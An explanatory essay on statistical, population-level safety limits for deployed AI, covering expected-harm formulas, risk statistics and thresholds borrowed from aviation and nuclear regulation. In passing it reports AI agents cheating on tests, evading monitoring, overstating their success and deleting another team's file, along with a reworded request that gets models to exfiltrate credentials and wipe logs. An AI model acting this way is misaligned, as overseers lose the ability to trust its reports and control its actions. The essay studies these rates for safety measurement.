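# Population-level statistical safety specifications for deployed AI

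## Why harm is often counted across users and not judged one reply at a time

A population-level statistical safety specification limits how often an AI system causes a stated kind of harm, or how much harm it causes in expectation, over all its users during a stated period. An example is "Fewer than one conversation in ten million gives a user working help with a poisoning." Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write many safety rules of a more familiar kind, which forbid a particular output everywhere. The case for counting harm across users starts from the requests those rules handle badly, where people with very different purposes send the same words.

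A language model produces its reply by random sampling. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, draws one, and repeats, so the same request sent twice can produce different replies. The developer therefore controls a response policy, which assigns a set of probabilities over replies to each request. The requests come from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs, users and settings in real use. The developer also adds safeguards, which are measures to stop users from obtaining harmful help. These include training the model to refuse, running classifiers that screen requests and replies, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from the model despite these safeguards.

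### One question, three senders

A chemistry student preparing for an exam, a cleaner about to start a shift and, very rarely, someone who wants to poison a relative might all ask which household cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Suppose all three type the same sentence and get the same reply.

The harm from an exchange is a function h(x, y, z) of the request x, the reply y, and everything about the sender that is hidden from the model, z. A rule about inputs and outputs depends only on x and y, so it must treat all three exchanges the same way. It must either allow the reply to the poisoner or deny it to the cleaner. A better-written rule of this kind would not help, because the exchanges differ only in z.

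The average of h does have a definite value, once the policy and the mix of senders are given:

The expected harm of a policy π on a message x is H(π | x) = E[h(x, y, z)], where h(x, y, z) is the harm when person z sends x and receives reply y. The average is taken over the people who send x and the replies π gives to it.

Computing it takes no knowledge of which sender is the poisoner. It takes knowledge of the mix.

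Harder examples come from biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, and someone trying to modify a virus might need it too. A safety system can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user can make one up.

Models respond to stated purpose, but experiments suggest that this gives little protection, since malicious users can word their requests to look legitimate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests to find files with credential-like names in cloud storage, copy them out and wipe the logs. The requests differed only in their opening text, yet all three models refused one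 version and carried out the other. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a similar pair of questions about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, though both asked for the same information.

Context can make a query more or less harmful than it looks. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested nine models on queries that look harmless and become problematic only when paired with a malicious motive. It also used 440 queries that look harmful but turn out to be harmless once the context is known.

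OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, accepts that some helpful answers will be misused. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that has a conceivable bad use. It relies on its usage policies and action against accounts to deal with the remaining misuse.

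### The expected harm of a policy

For a single request the average can be broken into parts that someone could at least try to estimate:

expected added harm = N × q × Δp × D

Here N is the number of people who send the request and q is the share of them who intend harm. Δp is the rise in each such person's chance of success when the model answers, and D is the damage one success does. Against this stands the benefit to everyone else, N × (1 − q) × b, where b is the average benefit per legitimate sender. Answering beats refusing when

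(1 − q) × b > q × Δp × D.

The number of senders, N, cancels out of the comparison, so it does not affect which policy is better. It does affect the total harm, which matters to anyone who wants to cap that total.

Suppose a million people ask the question about cleaning products, and ten of them intend harm. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of succeeding without the model and a 2% chance with its answer. The answer therefore adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected successes, or one extra poisoning for every ten million people who ask. The formula counts only this increase, usually called uplift, and not the 0.1 successes expected without the model. If a successful poisoning kills one person, and the answer keeps ten of the other 999,990 people from accidentally gassing themselves to death, then answering saves ten lives for an expected loss of 0.1 and is clearly the better choice.

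If the damage were a million times greater, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, and the ten saved would no longer matter to the decision. The senders, their intentions and the answer's benefit to the ten would all be unchanged.

A developer also has more than two policies to choose from. Suppose a partial answer, which warns about the dangerous combinations but leaves out quantities and conditions, still saves nine of the ten lives and raises each attacker's chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. The expected net number of lives saved per million senders is then:

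| Deaths per successful attack | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.9 | +8.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −99,990 | −9,991 | 0 |

A different entry is best in each row. Answering a random share of senders, such as half, never beats the best entry in a row, because its expected value is a weighted average of the entries. It does worse in practice than that average suggests, because a determined attacker can ask again. If harmful detail appears in 1% of replies, about 63% of the people who ask a hundred times will get it.

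The middle column is roughly what OpenAI now trains for. Under the older approach, a model learned to classify the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead train the model with a reward for each reply equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however useful it is. The safety score follows a policy based on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which is close to estimating Δp. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this method improved safety on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

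The middle column's numbers depend on a partial answer cutting the attacker's gain tenfold, and vagueness alone does not ensure that. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' replies to dual-use requests by the form of help they gave. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were still unsafe at a high rate, since an account of mechanisms and weak points can be useful even without instructions. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task did much better.

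The formula also wrongly treats the ten attackers as interchangeable. The exact quantity is the sum of each attacker's Δp times that attacker's D. If nine amateurs each gain one percentage point toward killing one person, they contribute 0.09 expected deaths. If the tenth is an expert who gains only a tenth of a point, but toward an attack that kills 10,000, the expert contributes 10, so the average sender is a poor guide to the total.

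Linder and colleagues assess defensive benefit and offensive risk differently because a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage. They add up the defensive benefit of a reply across all users and queries. They assess the offensive risk one reply at a time, combining the increase in an attacker's chance of completing an action with the harm of that action, and they state that they are not estimating danger at scale. In the terms used here, they estimate Δp and D and leave out N and q, apart from a rating of how often legitimate users would send such a request. All of these ratings are expert judgements.

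They acknowledge that an attacker can get around their method by splitting one job into many requests. Each request contributes almost nothing to the job, so every reply passes when judged alone. Adding up the contributions from each sender might catch the attack, which is another reason to look beyond individual replies.

### The constitution's many senders, and its absolute prohibitions

Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, suggests imagining the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message in a given context and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should decline them even if only "one in a thousand (or one in a million)" users could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the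 possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

The invented example shows where such figures could come from. When a successful attack kills one person, the full answer breaks even with refusal at a malicious share of about one in a thousand. When it kills a million, the break-even share is one in a billion, and at one in a million the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved by a thousand to one. A malicious share of one in a million is therefore negligible for a question about bleach but far too high for one about a pandemic pathogen, because the acceptable share depends on how many people an attack could kill.

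Besides this weighing, the constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported these as hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. Claude is not supposed to weigh them against benefits, however good the argument for doing so. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also combines weighing with fixed prohibitions. It prohibits detailed steps for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a precise methamphetamine recipe in any context, including historical or educational questions.

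I think telling a model to weigh expected effects but forbidding it to weigh the gravest ones is more consistent than it may look, though not completely consistent.

When the possible damage is large enough, the calculation across users favours refusal for any believable share of attackers, so a fixed rule gives the same answer without repeating the calculation. It also gives attackers no exception to argue for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a practical reason for explicit rules: the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the reply, and a specific rule makes its behaviour more predictable. The drawback is that the rule also turns away legitimate researchers, whatever context they give in the chat.

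### Average-case and worst-case standards

A written prohibition sets a worst-case standard, meaning the system must not show the behaviour on any allowed input. An average-case standard limits how often the behaviour occurs over the deployment distribution. Developers write worst-case standards, but so far they achieve something closer to an average-case one. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and that training cannot cover the many rare situations that appear only at scale.

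Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer may test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to answer billions of queries a day. A jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing may still work once in a million attempts, and for some harms a single success is enough to do serious damage. The average rate of harm is still a reasonable thing to measure, but the acceptable rate has to be lower for more severe harms.

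An average can also hide whether a model's failures fall on a few tasks or many. Uppaal and colleagues built 115 sets of requests, each around a single task, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. They measured Mean Safety, the share of safe replies over all three versions, and Triplet Safety, the share of tasks where the model is safe on every version. A model with 90% Mean Safety can have a Triplet Safety anywhere from 90%, if its failures fall on the same tasks, down to 70%, if each is on a different task. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety. Tasks involving poisons, toxic chemicals and other hazardous agents had some of the lowest Triplet Safety scores.

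Neither score estimates harm in deployment. A third of the prompts in the three-version test are openly malicious, whereas in the example above one sender in 100,000 is. To estimate expected harm from such scores, evaluators have to reweight them by how often each kind of request arrives in deployment. Yuan and colleagues came closer by drawing about 9,000 prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic and sampling four replies to each, but they picked prompts on safety-related topics, so their sample does not represent all traffic either.

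Both teams relied on graders, the people or models that label whether an output counts as the bad event. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies in *OpenSafeIntent* and was also one of the models under test, which is not ideal. Any grader is also limited because it reads only the request and the reply, and has no more information about the sender than the model did. It can label a reply as a policy violation but cannot tell whether anyone came to harm, so estimating harm from the violation rate still requires estimates of q, Δp and D.

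### The share who intend harm is unknown, and it moves

Nobody observes q, because people who intend harm do not say so. Labels based on wording are unreliable. Yuan and colleagues note that their own intent classifier labels some requests malicious when they are arguably dual-use. It is fair to question how useful a formula is when one of its factors is a guess.

Errors in the estimated share of malicious senders matter more when the estimate is close to the break-even point. In the bleach example, an analyst who estimates ten attackers in a million could be wrong by a factor of fifty and still be right to answer. In the pandemic example, the estimate could be a thousand times too high and refusing would still be better. In an intermediate case with 100 deaths per attack, a full answer and a refusal tie at exactly ten malicious senders in a million, so any error in that estimate could change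 which response is better.

The harder part of the objection is that q depends on the policy itself. If people learn that one model answers a question its competitors refuse, those who were refused will come to it. If the number of poisoners in the bleach example grows from ten to a thousand, the answer leads to about ten deaths, which cancels the whole benefit. Attackers also adopt whatever wording works. In a *Model Spec* example, a user asks for political persuasion tailored to his own circumstances, and OpenAI notes that if the model agreed, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

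A policy can also lower the share. Wybitul proposes refusing sensitive requests by default and unlocking them for users who pass a check, from a simple identity check costing under two dollars to a biosafety certificate. He estimates that even a crude version requiring verification for every question about pathogens would inconvenience the senders of only 0.85% of queries. This is a proposal, not a trial, and some attackers would hold valid credentials. But the logic is already in commercial use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Those safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The company offered the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. General users and this group may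 get different replies to identical requests because the mix of people sending them is different.

So the formula should treat q and N as functions of the policy, q(π) and N(π). The expected harm is still well defined, but it is harder to measure, because old conversations show who asked under the old safeguards, and a new policy may attract different users.

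## The parts of a statistical safety specification

"Fewer than one conversation in ten million gives a user working help with a poisoning" looks like a precise limit, but two auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether a developer has met it. They might count different conversations over different periods, or differ over who decides that the help would have worked and how sure they need to be. A fuller version would be:

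> In every calendar month, fewer than one in ten million of all conversations in the public app give a user help with a poisoning that two toxicologists both judge workable, and the developer has shown this with 95% confidence.

This version has seven parts. The bad event is help that both toxicologists judge workable. The unit counted is the conversation, the population is all use of the public app, and the period is a calendar month. The statistic is the mean rate, the number of bad conversations divided by the total number of conversations. The limit is one in ten million, and the required confidence is 95%.

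Without these parts, a specification is only a sentence such as "harmful outputs are rare". The rows below use the example of a chatbot with 100 million daily users who each get ten replies a day. That is a billion replies a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Each row leaves one part open and adds whatever detail the example needs.

| Part left open | "Yes, they are rare" | "No, they are not" |
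|---|---|---|
| Bad event | 1 reply in 100,000 helps someone commit violence | 1 reply in 200 is harmful if insults and wrong medical advice count too |
| Unit | 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful | About 1 user in 28 gets a harmful reply at some point in a year |
| Population | 1 in 100,000 of all replies is harmful | All the harmful replies are about self-harm, where they make up 1 in 100 |
| Period | The rate over the year was 1.3 in 100,000 | On the day of a faulty update it was 1 in 1,000 |
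| Statistic | The average message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply | One message that people pass around online has a 1 in 2 chance |
| Limit | Rare means under 1 in 10,000 | Rare means under 1 in a million |
| Confidence | 100,000 test replies included no harmful one | A system with twice the stated rate would pass that test 14% of the time |

The bad event can be hard to define even for a narrow topic. When Anthropic tested whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, it measured three different events: the model producing a particular sentence of instructions, the model producing the key word in that sentence given the words before it, and the key word appearing anywhere in a freely written reply. A model that gives the same instructions in a different word order passes by the first measure but fails by the third.

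The choice of denominator can matter just as much. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under baseline conditions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Dishonest passes therefore made up 15.4% of all attempts and 37.1% of passes. A buyer comparing benchmark scores would need the second figure. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench. Different models and auditing methods may explain much of that gap, but a share of logs and a share of passes would differ even if both audits had examined the same runs.

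### Six statistics and their formulas

A limit can apply to several statistics besides the mean rate. Most of them start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed input produces the specified behaviour when the model draws its reply at random. In Anthropic's definition, the elicitation probability of input xᵢ is

pᵢ = P(B(o) = 1),

where o is a random reply to xᵢ, and B(o) is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A single reply gives only a yes or a no. Sampling many replies to the same input gives an estimate of pᵢ, which Anthropic found to be small but above zero for many inputs.

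The table applies six statistics to three invented systems. Each system receives 1,000 inputs and gives one reply per input. In the formulas, n is the number of inputs, and dᵢ is the average damage when input i produces the bad event, which we set to 1 for every input. The cutoff τ is 5%, and the worst share α is 1%, or ten inputs.

| Statistic | Formula | Every input at 0.1% | Ten inputs at 10%, the rest at 0 | One input at 100%, the rest at 0 |
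|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | (1/n) × Σ pᵢ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected total harm | Σ pᵢ × dᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ) | 63% | 65% | 100% |
| Worst-query risk | max pᵢ | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency | share of inputs with pᵢ > τ | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Conditional value at risk | average pᵢ over the worst share α of inputs | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

All three systems have the same mean rate and the same expected total, so they would all pass or all fail a limit on either. Only the expected total, as written here, accounts for how bad each event is.

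Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad event. Each factor (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one reply is harmless, so the product is the chance that all replies are harmless. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input is dangerous, as in the column where every input is at 0.1%, and Anthropic found the same in its experiments. When the pᵢ are small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of events. This makes aggregate risk a poor measure for common harms. At 10,000 expected events a day it is practically 100%, and it would still be practically 100% if the developer cut the rate by nine tenths.

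It suits harms that should not happen even once. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% chance per year that the imaginary chatbot gives decisive help with a mass killing. The unit in that limit is effectively the year. The chatbot sends 365 billion replies a year, so the mean rate of such help has to stay below about one in 36 trillion replies.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs in a sample. Adding inputs to the sample can only raise this risk or leave it unchanged, so a limit on it has to state n. An attacker may still write an input worse than any in the sample, so the limit is not a worst-case guarantee.

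Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs that routinely produce the behaviour, as defined by a probability cutoff τ. Some settings have a natural cutoff. For questions with two possible answers, Anthropic used 50%, because a model that always picks its more likely answer chooses the bad one exactly when that answer's probability is above 50%. Elsewhere the cutoff is arbitrary and can produce odd rankings. In the table, the system with one certain failure has a lower behaviour frequency than the system with ten inputs that each fail 10% of the time, although its aggregate risk and worst-query risk are higher.

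Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The cases can be inputs, but they could also be users or days. Measured over users, it could be the average harm to the worst-off 1%. Measured over days, it would reveal a faulty update that a yearly average hides. Like the mean rate, it averages over every case in the group it covers, so one extreme case affects it less than it affects the maximum.

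The formula for aggregate risk assumes that replies fail independently, which is doubtful for AI agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying does not change the chance of at least one failure, because it can begin only after some agent has cheated, but it raises the expected number of failures.

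If the replies instead shared one hidden flaw that had a 0.1% chance of making all thousand fail together, the aggregate risk would be 0.1% rather than 63%. The expected number of failures would still be one, but there would be either no failures or a thousand.

### From replies to people

Converting a rate into a number of events takes one multiplication. A rate of 1 in 100,000 at one billion replies a day gives

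1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 harmful replies a day,

or 3.65 million a year. Converting it into a number of people requires knowing how the harmful replies fall across users. If they fall at random, each user of the imaginary chatbot gets 3,650 replies a year and has a 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3650 chance of at least one harmful reply. That is about 3.6%, or 3.6 million people.

Harmful replies may not be distributed randomly across users. A daily total of 10,000 could mean one each for 10,000 people or a hundred each for 100 people.

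| Measure for one day | 10,000 people, one each | 100 people, a hundred each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of users who get one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average number among the worst-off 10,000 users | 1 | 1 |
| Average number among the worst-off 100 users | 1 | 100 |
| Harm if every reply does equal damage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
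| Harm if only a person's first harmful reply matters | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harm if damage grows with the square of the number | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two days look the same under a limit on the share of replies, but the concentrated day looks a hundred times better under a limit on the share of users. Conditional value at risk shows the concentration only if it is calculated over a small enough share of the worst-off users. Over the worst-off 10,000 users, the two days have the same average.

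Total harm is the sum over all users of g(k), the harm done when one person gets k harmful replies, so which day is worse depends on the shape of g. With a poison recipe, one reply may be all an attacker needs and the next 99 add little, so the day with 10,000 recipients is worse. For a person losing touch with reality, a hundred replies that confirm a delusion may do far more than a hundred times the damage of one. Counting replies treats each one as equally damaging, however many the person has already had.

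### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. It estimates that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI says that some people fall into more than one category, so adding the groups would count them more than once.

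The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one worrying message can be enough to count a person for the week, even if most of their messages are about other things. If the people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. If they send three times as many, about one in 21 does.

The user and message figures for suicide cannot be compared in this way, because they measure different events as well as different units. The user figure, 0.15%, covers conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The message figure, 0.05%, covers both explicit and implicit indicators, and includes suicidal thoughts as well as planning or intent.

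Converting the weekly figures to a longer period also requires knowing how many people show signs in more than one week. If the same users remain active for thirteen weeks, the share who show signs of psychosis or mania at some point could be 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, or about 0.9% if different people do each week.

A count that judges each message alone may also miss a conversation that is worrying as a whole. OpenAI says elsewhere that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages.

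These shares describe the users' condition, not how often ChatGPT fails. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards in challenging mental health conversations in real traffic. It did not give the rate itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI did give absolute figures for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, where compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. But OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

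The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A specification that relies on expert judgement therefore needs a rule for cases where experts disagree. Counting a reply as bad when either of two experts objects gives a higher rate of bad replies than counting it only when both do. OpenAI also expects to refine its definitions, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with current ones. A developer that has to meet a limit year after year would need to keep using the old definition alongside any new one.

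### Gray Swan's rates over chosen scenarios

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes results from competitions in which red teamers try to expose a model's weaknesses by getting past its safeguards. In one set of results, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. A person with a 2.8% chance on each of a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time, so the people who never succeeded must have tried much less often or been much less skilled. A developer could therefore be far off if it estimated the number of successful attackers from the success rate per attempt alone.

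The tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. These are percentages of runs, although Faisal describes them as percentages of scenarios, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario.

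An average over 25 scenarios gives each of them a weight of one twenty-fifth. A rate over real use would be

Σ w(s) × r(s),

where w(s) is the share of real tasks that resemble scenario s, and r(s) is the cheating rate on it. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. If tasks like that one make up one in 10,000 of its real jobs and the rest resemble the other scenarios, its rate in use is 0.01%. If they make up half, it is 50%. The published ranking can help a buyer choose between agents, but it cannot show that an agent meets a limit on cheating in deployment unless someone estimates the weights, and many real tasks may resemble none of the 25.

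Even for the chosen scenarios, whether a model passes depends on the confidence required. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. It would meet a 5% limit if only the estimate counted, but not if the top of the interval had to be below 5%.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and others (2026) at the research organisation Transluce came closer to measuring a rate over real use. They examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents overstating their success at about the same rate. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use, so the rates may be different for other companies' agents working on other jobs. Comparing the 2% with Gray Swan's figures also can't show whether agents behave better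 or worse outside tests, because the behaviours counted and the units are different.

### Groups that an average can hide

A common objection to limits on averages is that a small group can fare badly while the average stays within the limit. According to OpenAI, about 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a model gave a dangerous reply to one in a hundred of those messages and to no others. The rate over all messages would be one in 200,000, which is within a limit of one in 100,000. If ordinary use doubled, the overall rate would fall by about half, although nothing had improved for the people at risk.

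The usual response is to set a limit for each group. If every group's rate is below the same limit, the overall rate is too, because it is a weighted average of the groups' rates. The limit can also be stricter for more vulnerable people. For example, a developer could require that fewer than one in 10,000 replies to messages with signs of suicidal intent be dangerous, whatever share of traffic those messages make up.

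Checking a separate limit for each group takes more data than checking one limit for all users. Twenty groups with the same limit need roughly twenty times as many tests as one, and small groups may not produce enough data to check. If a group sends 10,000 messages a month and its failure rate is exactly at a limit of one in 100,000, it would see a failure about once every ten months, so a monthly check would reveal almost nothing. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group. A classifier can recognise talk of suicide, with some errors, but finding out a user's age or diagnosis may mean collecting data the user would rather not share.

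Someone also has to think of the group in advance. Conditional value at risk over users partly avoids this problem, because it picks out the users who receive the most harmful replies, even if nobody knows what they have in common. But the developer must then link replies to accounts over the whole period, and the measure may miss a group whose members each suffer one serious failure.

Protecting each group can also conflict with reducing total harm. Suppose a safety team has time for only one of two fixes. The first would prevent 1,000 harmful replies a day across the general public, and the second would prevent 100 a day in a small group whose failure rate is far higher than everyone else's. If the replies are equally harmful, a limit on the average favours the first fix, while a limit for each group may require the second. Supporters of group limits accept the extra 900 harmful replies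 a day because they think nobody should face a much higher risk than other users to lower the total.

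## How the acceptable level of risk is set and divided

A risk threshold is the highest estimated risk, in likelihood and severity, that a decision-maker accepts. Toxicologists can judge whether an AI's reply gives workable help with a poisoning, and auditors can count such replies, but no measurement shows whether one such reply in ten million is low enough, so someone has to choose the threshold. A risk budget is a total amount of accepted risk shared among several hazards, companies or years. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants chose their numbers decades ago, using both evidence and judgement.

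### What the aviation and nuclear limits count

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits from several industries. In American aviation, failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The limit applies to failures, not deaths, so it is the same for a jet carrying 100 people and one carrying 400. It also applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls.

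AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on aircraft systems, explains why each type of catastrophic failure is limited to one per billion flight hours. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they acknowledge is arbitrary, and divided the limit equally among them.

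A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test, so manufacturers have to rely on calculation. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A software fault that stops both at once would make the true rate much higher.

British nuclear limits apply to the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. In many industries with two limits like these, an operator whose risk falls between them must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". That means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

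Such limits depend more on what people seem to tolerate than on accident records. Some regulators, including Britain's, looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Nuclear engineers estimate whether a plant complies by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from each fault to its possible outcomes (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

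Many regulators have copied the same limit on the risk to one person, one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry.

### Whether AI should have such a number

A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, whether or not it writes one down. Koessler and colleagues argue that writing it down in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks and spend its safety money where it prevents the most harm. A regulator that limits risk instead of prescribing safeguards can leave companies free to find better ones.

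The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. Aviation regulators had accident records, but analysts of AI catastrophes rely mostly on risk models and expert judgement. Companies know what their AI models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. If careful analysts put the yearly chance of an attack anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 does not settle whether to release the model.

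A fixed limit may also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to break a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring and releasing the agent, and have separate assessors estimate the probability of each, so that no single assessor controls the total. But if all the assessors are too optimistic, their errors multiply. If the attack has five stages and every probability is half what it should be, the final estimate is 32 times too low.

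For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and both colleagues worked, gave NIST similar advice. A NIST draft had recommended deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a threshold. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues replied that the estimates are too unreliable for that. They would use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several.

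### Capability thresholds as a substitute

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers can measure a model's abilities in a laboratory, but nobody can observe the probability of an attack that has not happened.

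Suppose a developer accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model causes a mass-casualty attack, and expects 100 people a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most one in a million, because 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000. The developer estimates how able a model must be to help that much, and makes this ability its threshold. (Estimating the added chance is a hard problem of its own.)

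If the number of people attempting attacks later rises to 1,000, the risk is ten times the limit, even though the model's scores have not changed. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for neglecting such outside factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study for the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect risk, such as changes in attackers' abilities.

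Capability thresholds can also be too strict. If a company considers whether an ability could cause a disaster but not how likely that is, it may restrict a model that few attackers could use or that society can defend against. For some harms, such as discrimination, there may be no dangerous ability to test for.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Cyberattacks and poisonings happened before chatbots existed, so developers often assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

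The choice of baseline can determine whether a new model meets a risk limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack would be 1.0% without AI, is 1.4% with the models already on the market, and would be 1.5% after a new release. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the present risk, which is within a limit of 0.2 points. But the risk would then be 0.5 points higher than without AI, which exceeds the limit. If five more releases each add 0.1 points, each is within the limit when compared with the market just before it, but the total risk reaches 2.0%, double the risk without AI.

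Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem and note that companies use many baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be no more dangerous. Also, a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often joins the models already in use.

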